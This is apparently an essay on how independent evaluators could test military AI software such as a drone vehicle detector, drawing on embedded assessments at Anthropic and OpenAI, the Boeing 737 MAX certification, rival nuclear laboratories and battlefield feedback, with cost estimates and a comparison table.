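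Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment that METR published three weeks after the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

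The public still learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, with the true figure possibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, so only someone who had read the private report could have known how much it left out.

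*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September 2026, and METR's later report criticised Anthropic's wording despite those ties, but the point about authority still holds.

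In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
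- OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security risks and conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other private information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report.

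Apollo Research's team of six has four months for its embedded pilot at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable, but that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what limited its work. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that limits on access might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

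Safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not employee-level. Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

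Financial conflicts of interest may become a bigger problem as embedded evaluation grows. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may profit when customers adopt the models it evaluates.

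Armed forces already have a stricter form of embedding. The Defense Contract Management Agency, part of the Pentagon, stations inspectors in suppliers' factories, and they can refuse goods that don't meet the contract. Such an inspector could sit with the engineers who train a vehicle detector. The supplier would have no say in who the inspector was or what she reported to the government.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

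Outsiders inside a firm can help a regulator, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the agency's work. The FAA has long approved employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to the company, according to the Transportation Department's Inspector General. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

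The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing at first let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The software also acted on a single sensor at a time, and bad readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

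FAA engineers might have missed the flaw too, and Boeing's employees knew the aircraft better. But those employees worked for a firm racing to match a new Airbus model. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and restricted delegation for new safety-critical features.

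An army that accepts a supplier's own test results because it lacks AI specialists takes the same risk. The assessment of MCAS also failed to keep up with an update to the system, which can happen far more often with software that changes every month.

### Two rival teams

The United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952. It has not exploded a warhead in a test since 1992, so the laboratories judge aging warheads from computer models, smaller experiments and old test data, and each reviews the other's work. Since about 2010, each laboratory has also had a team independently assess the other's warheads with its own computer codes.

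In *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the National Research Council thought well of peer review for the nuclear parts of a warhead, where each laboratory has a real rival. It was more concerned about Sandia, the laboratory that engineers most of the other parts and has no equivalent. These are expert opinions, because nobody can detonate a warhead to check whether the reviewers were right.

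Rival laboratories can also have too much in common to review each other independently. The same agency funds both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and from 2007 to 2018 the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel were partners in running both. People who expect to review each other every year also have some reason to soften their criticism.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of safety tests on the other's models, and both found faults. A competitor is good at finding weak points and has a strong reason to report them, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them. An army that let one supplier test another's detector would therefore need a neutral party to score the results. Using two government teams, such as the Army's test agency and the Air Force's, would avoid this problem. Rival teams are also better suited to testing vehicle detection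 than warheads, because they can check a detector's answers.

### What secrecy and war change

Each of these civilian models depends on something that armed forces often lack.

Licensed evaluators are supposed to work in the open. The public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be safe for a tool that writes personnel forms, but an enemy could use a statement that a detector fails in snow to decide when to move. The full report could go to Congress and a panel of cleared experts, but voters and rival firms would not see it. Embedded evaluators could publish even less. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and a model trained for the military would usually be internal-only.

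Security clearances can give the government, as the buyer, control over who evaluates a system. A fund might assign a licensed evaluator at random, but the evaluator couldn't start until the government had cleared its staff, which often takes many months. An official who disliked the choice could delay the clearance. The government could avoid this by clearing a pool of evaluators before anyone knows which system they will test. Small evaluators are also targets for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a foreign intelligence service would try harder if the same organization held targeting software.

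With few suppliers, a regulator loses some of its power to refuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can deny a license because the country can get electricity from somewhere else. An army with only one working detector will find it hard to accept a failing grade from any evaluator. A common fund also becomes less useful. If two firms pay nearly all the fees and sell mainly to the military, they will add the fees to their prices, and the Pentagon will end up paying the evaluators itself. The fund would still separate the evaluator's pay from the program manager's budget.

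Wartime urgency causes the most trouble for arrangements with many steps, because arbitration, second panels and retests could take longer than the fighting. An embedded inspector has an advantage because she knows the system before the emergency begins. Two teams can also work at the same time, which costs money but adds little time. Under any arrangement, the army could issue the software with limits while the evaluators finish.

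### The drone software under each arrangement

Suppose the vehicle detector's contract is worth $200 million, and the army sets aside 1 percent, or $2 million, for evaluation. Suppose also that fresh video, labels and trials with ordinary analysts cost $1.2 million under any arrangement. A government evaluator costs $250,000 a year and an outside one $400,000. These prices are guesses, as are the staffing levels:

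- DOT&E and the test agency use two evaluator-years, bringing the total to $1.7 million.
- A separate technical body uses three, because it has to learn the mission, for $1.95 million.
- A licensed evaluator uses three at the outside rate, for $2.4 million.
- Two outside evaluators spend two years at the supplier, for $2.8 million. The army still needs the trials, since embedding doesn't replace them.
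- Two rival government teams use two evaluator-years each and repeat a fifth of the trials, for about $2.4 million.

The scores in the table run from 0 to 2. A 2 means the supplier and the program office have little influence on the answer, and a 0 means one of them, or officials close to the purchase, can largely decide it. The scores are judgments and assume that each arrangement works as its supporters intend. The embedded column is based on the terms of the recent commercial pilots.

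| Question | Larger DOT&E | Separate body | Licensed evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Rival teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard? | 1: the service, with advice | 1: the service, with advice | 1: the service, with approved methods | 1: a scope agreed with the supplier | 1: the service |
| Who picks and pays? | 1: own staff, but the program pays for trials | 2: Congress | 2: the fund | 0: the supplier approves the team | 1: one office pays both |
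| Where do staff work next? | 1: federal limits with gaps | 1: the same limits | 0: no federal limits on private staff | 1: cooling-off periods | 2: the other team can expose leniency |
| Who controls access? | 1: depends on the contract | 0: the Pentagon and the supplier | 2: an arbitrator | 1: deep, but the supplier decides | 1: depends on the contract |
| Who can publish or stop it? | 2: reports to Congress and can limit use | 1: can publish but not stop | 1: can publish but not stop | 1: publishes with redactions | 0: the office that hired them |
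| Cost | $1.7 million | $1.95 million | $2.4 million | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |

The totals, from 4 to 6, are too close to rank the arrangements. The zeros are more useful because they fall under different criteria. None scores a 2 for the standard, because the service that wants the detector writes the requirement in all of them.

The dispute over the snow clips, in which the supplier blames a faulty camera, would go differently under each arrangement. DOT&E's officer could insist that the test agency check the clips the software passed for the same fault. A separate body would probably spot the statistical problem, if the Pentagon let it see secret video. A licensed evaluator could ask the arbitrator to order the camera's records. An embedded evaluator might have known about the snow problem for months, but the supplier could ask her to cut the example that proved it. With rival teams,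 the second team would run the detector on its own snow footage and count the vehicles it missed, without needing to settle the argument about the camera.

The 1 percent covers only the first two arrangements, but the most expensive arrangement costs just $800,000 more. Price is therefore a poor reason to choose among them for a contract this large. It matters more for small contracts. One percent of a $5 million contract for a targeting tool is $50,000, which pays a government evaluator for about ten weeks. A common fund could spend more than that on the tool, and less on a large contract for office software.

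### Competition and battlefield feedback

Some people in the defense industry think customers discipline suppliers better than any of these offices would. If several firms sell detectors and units can switch between them, a firm with a bad product loses business, whatever an evaluator concludes. Users also find problems that no tester thought of.

Ukraine has come closest to letting the units that use the equipment evaluate it. Its drone units earn points for strikes they confirm on video and can spend the points on equipment in an online marketplace. Makers learn quickly what works against Russian jamming. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that most small drones from American start-ups had performed poorly in combat in Ukraine.

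This is a strong argument for buying from several firms and listening to troops, but it works best when troops can see the failure. They can see a jammed drone fall, but a detector that misses a truck gives them no alert. If the detector misses most vehicles in snow, an analyst who looks only at its alarms may conclude that there was less traffic. Feedback from buyers is also weak evidence about harm to other people, because civilians near a wrongly chosen target have no points to spend on equipment.

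Troops' complaints can also be ignored. American submarine captains reported from the first months of the Second World War that their Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep or failed to explode. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo and barely tested it with live warheads, blamed the crews. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and found that they ran about 11 feet deeper than their settings. The Navy fixed the last major fault only in the fall of 1943. The bureau had no competitor, so the case is not evidence against competition. The field reports were right, but it took a test by someone outside the bureau to produce evidence the bureau couldn't dismiss.

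Competition also depends on measurement, because buyers can reward the better detector only if they know which one it is. The quickest way to find out is to run several products on the same video, which the firms have not seen. Once an army has trained its analysts on one firm's software and connected the software to its other systems, switching becomes expensive and the firm faces less threat of losing the customer.

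### Which safeguards cover each other

Some weaknesses are much worse in combination. If the supplier approves the embedded evaluators, decides what they see and can redact their evidence, and no government team tests the product, nobody outside the firm can check the result. Licensing evaluators does little good if the company still chooses among them, as banks chose among rating agencies. Secrecy makes friendships between evaluators and developers more worrying, because no outsider will read the report and notice that it is too lenient. The FAA's delegation to Boeing was risky partly because so few officials were left to supervise it. An enlarged DOT&E could have a similar problem. If it could block every AI tool but had too few people to test them, the services would soon ask for waivers.

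Other arrangements can also make up for each other's weaknesses. An embedded inspector who learns that the detector struggles in snow can tell the test agency, which then includes snow in the trials. She should not score the trials, because she may have worked alongside the engineers for two years. A second team can keep the first honest by repeating a fifth of the trials without warning, as in Gujarat. Unlike rival teams working for one office, DOT&E can report to Congress. Analysts can send complaints to the test agency as well as the supplier, so that a problem like the Mark 14's is not known only to the people who caused it.

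For the $200 million detector, keeping one government inspector at the supplier for two years would add $500,000 to the cost of the DOT&E arrangement. The repeat trials and another evaluator-year to run them would add about $490,000, bringing the total to roughly $2.7 million, or 1.35 percent of the contract.

Under this combination, the Secretary of Defense could still cut the inspector, both teams and DOT&E in one memo. Only a body outside the department can guard against that, such as a board that Congress funds directly and whose recommendations the Secretary must answer. The combination also needs more AI specialists than the Pentagon's test offices now have. If the army can't hire enough specialists, a licensed evaluator with cleared staff could serve as the second team, provided the program manager does not choose it.
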